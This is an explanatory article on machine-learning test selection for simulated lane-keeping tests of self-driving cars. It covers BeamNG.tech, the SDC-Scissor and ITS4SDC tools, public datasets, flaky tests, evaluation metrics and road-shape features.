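# Machine-learning test selection for simulated self-driving car testing

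## What a simulated driving test is and why safe runs are a cost

Simulation-based testing of a self-driving car connects the car's driving software to a virtual vehicle on a virtual road and checks whether the vehicle drives acceptably. Developers use it because trials on real roads are dangerous and hard to repeat under the same conditions. However, each test lasts about as long as the virtual drive, and a computer can generate new roads far faster than it can simulate driving on them. Machine-learning test selection is one way to reduce the time spent on simulation. A statistical model, trained on earlier tests and their results, predicts from the description of a new test whether the car will fail it, and the tester runs only the tests that the model predicts the car will fail.

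Most of the research concerns lane keeping, a car's ability to stay in its lane on a single road without other traffic. Lane keeping is a small part of driving, but the tests are simple enough to generate by the thousand.

### One lane-keeping test

The usual form of the test comes from a series of competitions for test-generating tools, which *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail. A test starts as a list of (x, y) points on a map, such as (20, 20), (60, 80), (110, 110), (160, 170), with distances in metres. The test framework joins the points with cubic splines, which are pieces of curve that meet without a kink, and lays a two-lane road along the result. The first point is the start and the last is the target. The weather is always sunny, the ground is flat and grass surrounds the road.

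Some lists of points don't form a usable road, so the framework rejects any road that crosses itself, turns too sharply or runs off the map, which measured 200 by 200 metres in the 2023 competition. The simulator places the car at the start of a valid road, and the driving agent (the software under test) has to drive it to the target without leaving the right-hand lane.

The pass/fail rule needs a threshold to distinguish a wheel brushing the line from a car leaving the road. This threshold, called the out-of-bound tolerance, is the fraction of the car that can be outside the lane before the car fails. The 2023 competition used 0.85 for one driving agent and 0.1 for another, slower one, and *SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Biagiola and Klikovits, 2024) kept both values. *SensoDat* (Birchler, Kehrer and colleagues, 2024), a public collection of simulated runs, used 0.5 to get a fairly even mix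 of passes and failures. Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues (2021), in *Single and Multi-objective Test Cases Prioritization for Self-driving Cars in Virtual Environments*, applied an older rule, which fails the car when it strays more than two metres from the centre of its lane.

A test is unsafe if the car fails it and safe if the car passes. The label depends on the test settings as well as the road. The same bend can be safe at a tolerance of 0.85 and unsafe at 0.1, or safe for a slow driver and unsafe for a fast one. Birchler, Ganz and colleagues (2022) point out in *Cost-effective Simulation-based Test Selection in Self-driving Cars Software* that such settings change the tests' labels and therefore the predictions of any model that learns from them.

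### The simulator and its drivers

Nearly all of this work uses BeamNG.tech, a simulator based on the driving game BeamNG.drive. It uses soft-body physics, which represents a vehicle as a mesh of masses and springs so that its parts can bend and break. Rigid-body simulators treat vehicles as made of rigid parts that cannot deform, which makes crashes and other violent manoeuvres less realistic. BeamNG.tech also has a Python programming interface that lets a script build a road, start the drive and read the car's sensors. Its maker gives researchers a free licence.

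The simulator comes with its own driving agent, BeamNG.AI, which has the geometry of the entire road before it sets off. It computes a path that keeps the car near the middle of the lane while driving as close to the speed limit as it can. A setting called the risk factor makes the agent more cautious or more reckless. The driving is smooth at 0.7 but becomes edgy at high values, and the car may cut corners. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues, 2022) says high values start at 1.2, while the paper by Birchler, Ganz and colleagues says 1.7. The experiments mostly use 1.0 (cautious), 1.5 (moderate) and 2.0 (reckless). In one of the datasets, the cautious driver failed 26% of its tests and the reckless one failed 96%.

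Driver.AI, an open-source alternative, is a trajectory planner that works out a maximum safe speed for each turn from the textbook formula for a car on a flat curve:

v = √(μ × r × g)

Here μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, r is the radius of the turn and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With μ at 0.8, the maximum speed is about 32 km/h for a turn with a 10-metre radius and about 64 km/h for one with a 40-metre radius. The user has to supply μ, and Birchler and colleagues found their value by trial and error.

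Neither agent uses a camera, so when one leaves the lane, the cause is its speed and steering on a particular sequence of bends, not glare or worn lane markings. The shape of the road could therefore plausibly predict the outcome. The lack of a camera also means that results with these agents can be applied only cautiously to cars that steer by camera, such as those running Dave-2, the neural network that served as the slower agent in the competitions.

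Generator programs create the roads. Frenetic uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines roads and keeps those that bring the car closest to the edge. FreneticV extends Frenetic to produce fewer invalid roads. AmbieGen searches for roads that are likely to cause a failure and different from one another.

### What a run costs

A unit test, which checks one small piece of a program on its own, finishes in milliseconds. A simulated drive takes thousands of times longer. Birchler and colleagues write that a single driving scenario can easily take several minutes, but their own measurements are lower. BeamNG.AI, at the moderate setting, took 12 hours and 17 minutes to drive one set of 3,559 roads. That is 12.4 seconds per test, and the longest test lasted 21.4 seconds. In the same study, they put an average safe test at around 24 seconds. For short roads like these, tens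 of seconds is a better estimate than minutes. That is still slow, since 3,559 unit tests at ten milliseconds each would finish in 36 seconds.

Simulated driving tests are costly partly because the car has to cover the distance. At 50 km/h, it needs about 14 seconds to drive 200 metres, unless the simulator runs faster than real time. The prioritisation study by Birchler and colleagues therefore treats the cost of a test as proportional to the length of the road, along with the cost of rendering the scene. The simulator also has to compute the physics of the car and its surroundings, which ordinary software tests do not involve and which requires expensive graphics hardware. The test also exercises the complete driving system, whereas a unit test exercises one function. *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) names cost as the greatest limit on the use of simulators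 for testing.

Much of that time goes on roads the car handles well, even when the generator is designed to find failures. In the 2023 competition, each generator had three hours per run. Against BeamNG.AI, the winning tool, CRAG, averaged about 266 valid roads and 43 failures, while Spirale averaged about 340 valid roads and less than one failure. The most productive tool of the 2024 competition, OptAngle, found 167 failures in about 360 valid roads, so more than half of its roads were still safe.

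Birchler and colleagues call safe tests "uninformative" or "irrelevant" in their papers on selection, which makes sense because their aim is to find faults. A failure gives developers a specific road on which to reproduce the fault and look for its cause, while a pass reveals no new fault. Passes are still needed to estimate how often the car fails. Some failures are also more useful than others. Biagiola and colleagues observe that similar failures probably expose the same weakness, which is why their competition scored the variety of failures a tool found.

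### Choosing tests before any of them runs

Software engineers have long had test collections too large to run in full. The problem is most familiar from regression testing, in which developers repeat old tests after changing a program to make sure that the change has broken nothing. Yoo and Harman (2007), in *Regression Testing Minimisation, Selection and Prioritisation*, separate three ways of coping, all of which start from an existing pool of tests:

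- Minimisation removes redundant tests. Given a list of requirements and a record of which tests satisfy each one, it looks for a small set that still satisfies them all.
- Selection picks a subset to run on the new version of the program, usually the tests that bear on the changed code.
- Prioritisation puts the whole pool in order, so that the most useful tests run first, and discards nothing. The tester can stop at any point.

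With a pool of 100 roads, minimisation might drop nine of ten near-identical hairpins, selection might choose 40 roads for one night's run, and prioritisation would rank all 100. Yoo and Harman note that a tester can turn any ranking into a selection by taking the first n tests.

Research on driving tests uses the word "selection" more loosely. The 2025 competition asked entrants for the tests most likely to expose a fault, without reference to a change in the code. Earlier experiments did not select tests by code change because, according to Birchler and colleagues, neither BeamNG.AI nor Driver.AI had a previous version to compare with. "Minimisation" has also changed meaning. The *Functional Overview* of SDC-Scissor, the best-documented selection tool, uses it to mean cutting a single test down to the stretch of road that causes the failure, and lists this function as not implemented.

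The harder difference from ordinary software is that the tester has little information when choosing a test. Conventional methods often rely on code coverage, a record of which lines or branches of the program each test executed. Methods for other machines that interact with the physical world compare tests by their signals, meaning the recorded state of the simulated objects at each time step, or by how often each test has revealed faults before. All of this information comes from running the test, so it doesn't exist for a newly generated road, and producing it would require the simulation that the tester hopes to avoid. The tester has only the car's starting state and the road itself, from which a program can compute features such as total length, number of turns and tightest radius in a fraction of a second.

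### Four measures of a selector

A classifier uses those features to flag the tests in the pool that it predicts will be unsafe. The classifier and the rule that decides which tests to run together form a selector. The literature sometimes uses "unsafe" for both predictions and results, which can be confusing because a flagged test can turn out to be safe. An invented pool of 100 tests shows the possible combinations of prediction and result for a selector that runs every flagged test and skips the others.

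| | Flagged and run | Not flagged, skipped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Safe | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The unsafe share, π, is the fraction of the pool that is unsafe (20 of 100, or 20%). Recall, r, is the fraction of the unsafe tests that the selector flags (16 of 20, or 80%). The false-alarm rate, f, is the fraction of the safe tests that it flags (24 of 80, or 30%). Precision is the fraction of the flagged tests that are unsafe (16 of 40, or 40%). The 2025 competition reports precision as the fault-to-selection ratio.

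In this example the tester runs 40 tests instead of 100, finds 16 failures and misses the other four. Choosing 40 tests at random would have found about eight failures, because a random sample has on average the same unsafe share as the pool. The precision of 40% is twice what random selection would give, so precision means little unless the unsafe share is also reported. Recall and the false-alarm rate are each calculated from a single row of the table, so adding more safe roads of the same kind to the pool would lower precision but leave both of them unchanged.

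### SDC-Scissor

Much of the evidence comes from SDC-Scissor, a tool by Birchler and colleagues ("SDC" stands for self-driving car). It has five components. The Test Generator produces roads, by default with Frenetic. The Test Executor runs them in the simulator and records whether each run passes or fails. These labelled runs are the examples a classifier learns from. The Features Extractor computes the road features. The Benchmarker trains several kinds of classifier on the labelled runs and finds the best by comparing their precision, recall and a score that combines the two. The Predictor applies the chosen classifier to roads that haven't been simulated. A tester uses the first four components to build a selector, and afterwards only needs to generate roads, extract their features, run the Predictor and simulate the roads it flags. The tool's designers built it around BeamNG.tech but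 kept the connection to the simulator separate from the rest, and its documentation now also lists CARLA, another driving simulator.

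## Building a record of past test runs

A classifier learns from labelled runs, which are roads that a car has already driven in the simulator, each stored with its pass or fail result. Every labelled run requires a full simulation, so the tester has to spend simulation time building the record before selection can save any.

The tester builds the record by generating roads, discarding the invalid ones, simulating a drive on each remaining road and storing the result. In *An LSTM-based Test Selection Method for Self-Driving Cars*, Güllü, Shah and Pfahl (2025) started a new simulation for every road and ended it as soon as the car broke the lane rule or reached the target.

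Each record needs at least the list of road points and the test result. A useful record also includes the driving agent, its risk factor and speed limit, the vehicle, the out-of-bound tolerance and the simulator version, because the result depends on all of them. For example, Güllü and colleagues note that the cars in BeamNG.tech differ in tyres, suspension and weight distribution, so one car may manage a turn at 50 km/h that another can't.

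Some records also include a log of the car's position during the drive. A selector can't use this log as an input, but a tester can use it to apply a stricter lane rule later, at least approximately, without rerunning the simulation. Applying a looser rule is harder if the simulation stopped at the first violation, because the log won't show how much further the car would have strayed.

### Unsafe shares in the SDC-Scissor data

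Birchler and colleagues built their main dataset for SDC-Scissor from 8,500 tests, using two driving agents in four configurations. The dataset has 14,175 rows because some tests ran in more than one configuration.

| Driving agent | Labelled runs | Unsafe | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamNG.AI, cautious | 1,178 | 312 | 26% |
| BeamNG.AI, moderate | 5,638 | 2,543 | 45% |
| BeamNG.AI, reckless | 1,729 | 1,655 | 96% |
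| Driver.AI | 5,630 | 1,045 | 19% |

The first three rows come from the same software with only the risk factor changed. The driving agent influenced which roads SDC-Scissor generated, so each row has a different mix of roads and the comparison is not fully controlled. Still, the risk factor is the obvious explanation for most of the 70-point difference.

The share of unsafe roads also depends on the road generator. In the 2023 competition, BeamNG.AI failed on about 16% of the valid roads from CRAG and on fewer than 0.3% of those from Spirale. A tester who changes the car or the generator therefore has to measure the share again.

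The share of failures also depends on what counts as a test. Birchler and colleagues cut the moderate driver's roads into 74,976 segments and labelled each segment separately. The same 2,543 failures then made up 3% of the data instead of 45%.

### Two public datasets

SensoDat, the public collection that Birchler and colleagues released in 2024, has 32,580 executed tests, of which 12,654 (39%) failed. The roads come from Frenetic, FreneticV and AmbieGen. For each run, the database holds the settings, the result, the car's position over time and readings such as wheel speed and brake temperature from 81 simulated sensors.

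The tests fall into 36 collections, most with more than 850 tests, though the smallest has only 47. The tests in a collection share one generator, one driving setting and one pass/fail rule, so each collection can serve as a separate test pool. The 2025 selection competition used them this way. Its random baseline gives a rough idea of how much the share of unsafe tests varies between collections. Birchler and colleagues report that 22% to 56% of the randomly chosen tests failed, depending on the collection, with a mean of 38%. The baseline chose only about 88 tests per collection on average, so each collection's failure rate would typically be off by around five points by chance alone.

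Güllü and colleagues made a dataset of 10,000 roads generated by Frenetic, all driven by BeamNG.AI with a risk factor of 1.5, a top speed of 120 km/h and a tolerance of 0.5. The car failed on 3,853 roads and passed on the other 6,147.

They also removed a kind of false pass. On some roads the target was very close to the start, and the driving agent occasionally reversed towards it or made an abrupt manoeuvre at the start instead of following the road. The simulator recorded a pass because the car had reached the target without breaking the lane rule. A classifier trained on these runs could learn that roads that loop back to their start are safe, although the car had never driven the loop. An automatic check on the distance driven would catch many of these cases, because the car would have driven much less than the length of the road.

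### What the lane rule measures

Lowering the tolerance can turn a given drive from a pass into a failure, but never the reverse, so a dataset's builders can raise or lower its unsafe share by choosing the tolerance. SensoDat's 39% unsafe share partly reflects its makers' choice of 0.5 to balance the dataset. A team that plans to use a selector on its own car should instead set the tolerance by what it considers a failure, and accept the resulting balance.

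In *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?*, Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) examined whether the lane rule matches what people would call unsafe. They showed 50 participants simulated drives from BeamNG.tech and CARLA, on a screen and through a virtual-reality headset. The participants rated the safety of each drive from 1 (very unsafe) to 5 (very safe). They rated drives that passed the lane rule as safer than drives that failed it, and their comments on the failures often mentioned the car leaving the road.

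Obstacles widened this gap. Participants judged failing drives significantly less safe when there were obstacles, while their ratings of passing drives did not change significantly. The lane rule doesn't capture this difference in severity, because it gives a failure the same label with or without obstacles. The rule can also pass a drive that most people would call dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, the car ignores a speed bump and heads for solid roadside posts at 50 km/h, and in another it runs a red light. Both tests pass because the cars stay in their lane.

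The study used only three roads, one of them a warm-up that nobody rated, so it can't show which tolerance comes closest to human judgement. It supports the lane rule as a reasonable label on an empty road, but on a road with obstacles or traffic lights, a classifier trained on lane-rule labels would learn to skip some tests that a person would want to see.

### Tests with unstable results

A test is flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails even though neither the test nor the driving software has changed. In the SDC-Scissor study, Birchler and colleagues found that 1% to 5% of their tests were flaky, depending on the definition of failure, and discarded them.

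*Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of instability. Soft flakiness is the difference between a test's highest and lowest scores over repeated runs. A test is hard flaky if its scores fall on both sides of the pass/fail threshold. Suppose each run is scored by the largest fraction of the car that leaves the lane, and the threshold is 0.5. One road scores 0.46, 0.49 and 0.52 in three runs, and another scores 0.10, 0.13 and 0.16. Both have a soft flakiness of 0.06, but only the first is hard flaky. Small variations are therefore most likely to change the labels of roads that score near the threshold, and moving the threshold changes which roads those are.

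Amini and colleagues reran random tests in five set-ups, three with CARLA and two with BeamNG. The share of hard-flaky tests ranged from 1% to 74%, depending on the set-up and the safety requirement. The rate was lowest in the lane-keeping set-up from the tool competitions, where Amini and colleagues call hard flakiness virtually negligible. That set-up uses BeamNG, which was flakier than CARLA overall, so the low rate more likely comes from having one car on an empty road, which leaves little room for small differences to grow.

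Later work on traffic scenarios supports this finding. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 CARLA scenarios ten times each and found that 96 (43.6%) were flaky. In their earlier workshop study, from 2025, the figure was over 31%. In MetaDrive, a lighter simulator with a different driving agent, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky.

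These percentages are not directly comparable with the 1% to 5% from SDC-Scissor, because Osikowicz and colleagues call a scenario flaky if the number of violations changes between runs. A car that runs one red light in the first run and two in the second counts as flaky even though it fails both times. Their breakdown by type of violation is more useful for lane keeping. Among the flaky CARLA scenarios, the number of collisions with other vehicles had an average standard deviation of 0.32 across the ten runs, compared with 0.02 for driving out of lane. In one of the flakiest scenarios, a neighbouring car sometimes sped up and cut in ahead of the test car, causing a severe crash, and sometimes stayed behind and caused a milder one.

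Repeated runs had already diverged by the third sensor observation in 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, which Osikowicz and colleagues attributed to how the simulator sets up a scenario. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and concurrency (several computations running at once, in an order that can vary) as other possible causes.

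Discarding flaky tests is simple, but it removes borderline roads from the data, and those are probably the hardest to predict. A new pool of tests still contains such roads, so a classifier may do slightly worse on it than in its evaluation. If 1% to 5% of tests are flaky, the effect should be small, but in a set-up like the CARLA one, discarding them would remove nearly half the record.

Finding flaky tests takes repeated runs. If a car fails on a road in one run out of five on average, two runs have only a 32% chance of producing both a pass and a failure, and ten runs have an 89% chance. A single failure proves that the car can leave the lane on that road. A single pass is weaker evidence, because the car may still fail on another run. Amini and colleagues compared random testing that ran each test once with a version that repeated each test and kept the worst result. The second version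 found between 12 and 888 more failures, depending on the set-up.

Some methods need less simulation than running every test ten times. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to spot flaky tests from a single run, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 82% to 96% in three of their set-ups. A tester could then repeat only the tests flagged as flaky. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running each test in two simulators, because results are expected to be more reliable where the two agree. For lane keeping, where few labels are unstable, doubling the simulation work would be hard to justify.

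### When the simulator changes

An update to the simulator can make an entire record obsolete. BeamNG.tech isn't backward compatible, so when Birchler and colleagues moved to a newer version during the SDC-Scissor study, they generated a new dataset for part of their evaluation. It contains 3,559 tests of the moderate driver, of which 1,334 (37%) failed, compared with 45% in the older data. The roads were also new, so the update may not explain the difference.

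A tester can check whether the old record is still usable by rerunning a few hundred of its roads in the new version and counting how many results change. If results change no more often than they do between two runs in the same version, the record is still usable. Otherwise, its results reflect an outdated car and simulated world, and mixing them with new runs would give the classifier contradictory examples.

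### Rebalancing the training data

When unsafe tests are rare, a classifier can have high accuracy and still find no failures. On the Driver.AI data, one that labels every road safe would be right 81% of the time. Many learning methods tend towards this result because they minimise total errors, and most of the examples are safe.

Random oversampling counters this by copying randomly chosen examples of the rarer class until the two classes are the same size. A training set made up of 80% of the Driver.AI runs contains about 836 unsafe roads and 3,668 safe ones. After oversampling, each unsafe road appears about 4.4 times on average, so missing one counts as much in training as several false alarms. The copies add no new information about what makes a road unsafe.

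The tester has to set the evaluation data aside before copying any roads. Otherwise copies of the same road can end up in both the training and evaluation data, and the classifier gets credit for recognising a road it was trained on. The evaluation data must also have the same proportion of unsafe tests as the pool the selector will choose from. Birchler and colleagues followed this rule when they compared classifiers, oversampling the training data and leaving the test data unbalanced.

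The invented pool from the previous section, with 20 unsafe and 80 safe roads, shows what happens otherwise. The selector had a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 30%. Suppose someone balances this pool by counting every unsafe road four times.

| Evaluation data | Unsafe roads | Safe roads | Unsafe roads flagged | Safe roads flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pool | 20 | 80 | 16 | 24 | 40% |
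| Rebalanced pool | 80 | 80 | 64 | 24 | 73% |

The selector makes the same predictions in both rows, and its recall and false-alarm rate don't change. Its precision rises from 40% to 73% only because the copies add correct flags but no false alarms. A tester who trusted the 73% figure would expect about 29 failures from the 40 flagged roads but find 16.

Changing the share of unsafe tests in the evaluation data is legitimate if it is done to imitate different test pools. For another experiment, Birchler and colleagues built four pools in which about 5%, 20%, 40% and 70% of the tests were unsafe, and reported the results for each.

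Results from datasets that are balanced throughout need more care to interpret. Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles*, drew 6,122 tests from SensoDat so that exactly half were failures. This suits their aim of finding which features separate failures from passes, but any precision measured on such data applies to a pool in which half the tests are unsafe. For the selector in the example, a precision of 73% on balanced data would fall to about 38% on roads like those in the Driver.AI set.

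## Predicting the outcome from the shape of the road

A classifier needs the same set of features for every road, however many points the road has. SDC-Scissor reduces each road to a few statistics, such as its length and the radius of its tightest turn. A classifier can't learn from anything the description leaves out, so later work has mostly aimed to describe the road better, either by keeping the bends in order or by representing the road as an image.

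### SDC-Scissor's road features

SDC-Scissor treats a road as a series of segments, each a straight, a left turn or a right turn. It measures the angle and radius of every turn, then calculates sixteen features. The ranges below come from the roads that Birchler and colleagues generated.

| What the features describe | Features | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Total length of the road | 51 to 3,318 m |
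| Distance | Straight line from start to target | 0 to 490 m |
| Composition | Number of left turns, right turns and straights | up to 18, 17 and 11 |
| Total turning | Sum of all turn angles | 105° to 6,420° |
| Angle of the turns | Minimum, maximum, mean, median, standard deviation | single turns of 15° to 345° |
| Radius of the turns | Minimum, maximum, mean, median, standard deviation | single turns of 2 to 47 m |

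Suppose a road has a 90° turn with a radius of 40 metres, a 60° turn with a radius of 25 metres and a 120° turn with a radius of 9 metres. Its total angle is 270°, its mean angle is 90°, its minimum radius is 9 metres and its mean radius is about 25 metres.

For one of their experiments, Birchler and colleagues added two "diversity" features. They drew a straight line between the ends of each segment and measured the area between that line and the road. One feature is the sum of these areas over the whole road, and the other is their mean. They expected a larger area to indicate a more varied and therefore more dangerous road.

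Geometry gives a reason to doubt this. For a turn with radius r and angle θ (in radians), the area is r²/2 × (θ − sin θ), so it grows with the square of the radius. A right-angle turn with a 7-metre radius encloses about 14 square metres, while a gentler one with a 40-metre radius encloses about 457, even though the tighter turn is harder to drive. Birchler and colleagues point out another weakness: the features ignore the length of the road.

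### Why the tightest bend matters

Driver.AI plans its speed with the formula v = √(μ × r × g), which gives the physical speed limit for any car on a flat turn. With a friction coefficient μ of 0.7, the car can take a turn with a 7-metre radius at up to about 25 km/h and one with a 47-metre radius at up to about 65 km/h. Above these speeds, the tyres can't supply enough sideways force, and the car slides outwards.

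The minimum radius therefore determines the lowest speed the car has to slow down to on the road. The mean radius can hide a sharp turn. A road with four 40-metre turns and one 7-metre turn has a mean radius of 33.4 metres, which corresponds to a limit of about 54 km/h. A car that enters the 7-metre turn at that speed is going more than twice as fast as the limit for that turn.

Birchler and colleagues ranked the features by information gain and by correlation, using their older data for the moderate BeamNG.AI driver. Information gain is how much knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about the result, and correlation is how closely the feature and the result vary together. Both measures rank the minimum radius first and give the same top eight features.

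| Feature | Information gain | Correlation with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum radius | 0.140 | 0.342 |
| Mean radius | 0.087 | 0.326 |
| Total angle | 0.085 | 0.332 |
| Number of left turns | 0.084 | 0.330 |
| Number of right turns | 0.077 | 0.316 |
| Standard deviation of radius | 0.067 | 0.270 |
| Median radius | 0.050 | 0.257 |
| Length | 0.039 | 0.222 |

The correlations have no minus signs, so they apparently show only the strength of each relationship, not its direction. The information gains are small. Passes and failures are almost equally common here, so the uncertainty about a result is close to one bit. If the table gives the gains in bits, as is usual, knowing the minimum radius removes about a seventh of that uncertainty. The gains can't simply be added together, because a road with a very tight turn also tends to have a lower mean radius.

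The features' order of importance changes with the roads. In their later paper on the SDC-Scissor software, Birchler and colleagues explain that these older roads came from AsFault, an earlier generator, and add a second dataset from Frenetic. For the moderate driver on the Frenetic roads, the most important road features were total length, the distance from start to target and the median radius. They measured importance differently this time, by adding up how much each feature helps the trees of a random forest separate passes from failures.

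That second ranking may exaggerate the importance of length, because the analysis also included simulation time, which a selector can't know before a run. If the simulation stops when the car leaves its lane, a long road with a short simulation time is almost certainly a failure. Length would then look important because it helps identify failures when combined with simulation time.

### How the classifiers decide

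Birchler and colleagues first compared four of the classifiers that SDC-Scissor can train.

Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score z. It converts the score to a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so a score of 0 means a 50% chance of failure and a score of 2 means 88%. Training finds the weights that best fit the labelled runs. In basic logistic regression, an extra metre of minimum radius changes the score by the same amount on every road, so the model can't represent a tight bend being dangerous on one kind of road and harmless on another.

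A decision tree sorts roads using a series of yes/no questions, such as whether the minimum radius is below 10 metres and, if so, whether the road has fewer than four turns. Each path through the questions leads to a group of training roads, and the tree predicts the more common result in that group. A tree can represent combinations of features, but with enough questions it starts to fit chance patterns in the training data. SDC-Scissor builds its tree with a method called J48.

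A random forest trains many decision trees and combines their predictions by voting. Each tree is trained on a random sample of the roads, and each of its splits uses a feature chosen from a random subset, so the trees make different mistakes and some of these cancel out.

Naive Bayes compares how common each feature value is among unsafe and safe roads, then multiplies the ratios. Suppose a minimum radius of 9 metres and a mean radius of 20 metres are each twice as common among unsafe roads as among safe ones. If the two classes are equally common, the estimated odds of failure are four to one. The method is called naive because it treats the features as independent evidence, even though the same tight bend may have caused both values. This assumption often makes the probabilities too extreme.

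### Scores for the moderate driver

Birchler and colleagues trained the classifiers on 80% of the AsFault runs with the moderate driver and tested them on the rest. Logistic regression had the highest F1 score for unsafe tests, at 71%. The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if precision and recall are both high.

The table gives the published results for unsafe tests, except in the last two columns, which give the results that the paper lists for safe tests, for a reason explained below.

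| Classifier | Precision, unsafe | Recall, unsafe | Precision, safe | Recall, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 78.1% | 65.3% | 64.8% | 77.8% |
| Random forest | 75.8% | 62.7% | 62.5% | 75.6% |
| J48 decision tree | 69.2% | 67.4% | 61.5% | 63.5% |
| Naive Bayes | 79.3% | 53.2% | 59.3% | 83.1% |

The labels "safe" and "unsafe" may be swapped in the moderate driver's results. The share of unsafe tests can be calculated from a classifier's precision, recall and false-alarm rate. For all four classifiers, this gives an unsafe share of about 55%, but in the dataset 45% of the runs were unsafe and 55% were safe. For the other drivers (cautious, reckless and Driver.AI), the same calculation gives shares close to the recorded ones.

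If the labels are swapped, logistic regression had a precision of 65% and a recall of 78%, rather than the reverse. It would then find more of the failures but also flag 35% of the safe roads instead of 22%. The paper's abstract gives 65% precision and 80% recall, which is closer to the swapped version. In both versions, recall exceeds the false-alarm rate by 43 percentage points, so the classifier clearly does better than chance.

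Prediction works less well on Frenetic's roads. With the same driver and features, Birchler and colleagues report a precision of 45.8% and a recall of 60.9% for logistic regression. About 34% of those roads were unsafe, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 37%, only 24 points below the recall. Naive Bayes found 92.5% of the failures on these roads but also flagged about 71% of the safe roads.

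### A ceiling near 60%?

Birchler and colleagues then tried to improve the predictions by adding the diversity features and running a grid search, which trains a model with every combination of a list of settings and keeps the best. They tried more than 700 combinations across six classifiers. They scored each by the average of its F1 for safe tests and its F1 for unsafe tests, weighted by the number of tests in each class.

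| Classifier | Best average F1 | F1 for unsafe tests |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 60.0% | 41.0% |
| J48 decision tree | 59.5% | 42.6% |
| Support vector machine | 58.0% | 28.0% |
| Random forest | 57.8% | 35.1% |
| Logistic regression | 52.0% | 12.0% |
| Gradient boosting | 48.0% | 0.0% |

The last column corrects what looks like another swap of labels, for J48 and the random forest. Their published averages make sense only if the class labelled "unsafe" is the larger one, but it was the smaller one for the other four classifiers. A support vector machine separates the two classes with the widest possible margin, and gradient boosting builds a series of small trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones.

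Birchler and colleagues conclude that road features can predict the result only up to an average F1 of about 60%. They think this is because a road contains too little information about a complex physical simulation. They suggest combining road features with measurements from the drive, such as speed and steering angle near a failure. These measurements may help explain failures, but they can't help a tester decide whether to run a test.

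The search doesn't establish a general limit on predicting outcomes from road shape, since logistic regression had already scored 71% on the AsFault roads with default settings. The tuned models did worse because they were tested on different roads. Their results are consistent with the newer set of 3,559 tests, in which 63% of the roads were safe. Gradient boosting labelled every road safe, and doing so on that set would give exactly the 77% F1 it scored for safe tests.

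The training method may also have hurt the models' performance. Birchler and colleagues say they oversampled the rarer class in their earlier experiments, where they split the data once, but they don't mention doing so for the grid search. Without oversampling, classifiers tend to favour the larger class, as most of these did.

Roads may also contain more information than these scores suggest. The car and settings stay the same, so the road is almost the only thing that differs between tests, and few results change when a test is repeated. Güllü and colleagues also found that changing the out-of-bound tolerance between 20% and 100% left their labels unchanged, because a car that was a fifth of the way out usually kept sliding. If the result depends so heavily on the road, a predictor with all the road points and enough training data should be right most of the time.

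SDC-Scissor's features discard some of that information. Swapping a road's start and target reverses the order of its segments and turns each left turn into a right turn. Mirroring the road then restores the original turn directions. The resulting road has the same values as the original for all sixteen features and both diversity features, so SDC-Scissor has to make the same prediction for both. But if the original starts with a hairpin and ends with a long straight, the new road starts with the straight and ends with the hairpin.

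### Keeping the bends in order

The difference matters because the car carries its speed from one part of the road to the next. Suppose a car accelerates from a standstill at 3 m/s² towards a bend with a 20-metre radius. With μ at 0.7, the car can take the bend at up to about 42 km/h. If the bend is 20 metres from the start, the car reaches it at 39 km/h and gets round. If the bend is 120 metres away, the car would reach it at 97 km/h without braking, so whether it gets round depends on how early and how hard the driver brakes.

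Güllü and colleagues built ITS4SDC (Intelligent Test Selector for Self-Driving Cars) around this point. They first tried SDC-Scissor's approach on their 10,000 Frenetic roads and found no clear difference between the features of passing and failing roads. An apparent difference in a small sample faded as the dataset grew. *ITS4SDC at the ICST 2025 Tool Competition* (Güllü, Shah and Pfahl, 2025) gives the example of a sharp turn at the start of a road, which the car can survive because it hasn't picked up speed.

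The longer paper adds other cases. A car may get through two bends in a row because the first slows it down for the second. It may fail on a gentle bend after a long straight. It may also get round a bend just before the target because the driving agent is already slowing down to stop.

ITS4SDC turns a road into a prediction in five steps:

1. It takes the 197 points of the interpolated road and joins each point to the next, which gives 196 short segments.
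2. For each segment, it calculates the length and the change of direction from the previous segment. It sets the first change to zero, so turning the whole road on the map makes no difference.
3. A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, processes these pairs of numbers in order from start to target. An LSTM has a set of memory values that it updates at each step. Training determines how much of the old memory it keeps and how much new information it adds.
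4. A second pass processes the segments in reverse, from target to start. This makes the LSTM bidirectional.
5. A final layer combines the two passes into a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the car will pass. ITS4SDC predicts a pass if the number is above 0.5.

The four-point road from the first section, (20, 20), (60, 80), (110, 110), (160, 170), has three segments about 72, 58 and 78 metres long. The road turns 25° right after the first segment and 19° left after the second. Without interpolation, and with left turns as positive angles, the input is (0°, 72), (−25°, 58), (19°, 78). Reversing the road would change the order of these pairs, a change that SDC-Scissor's features could not capture.

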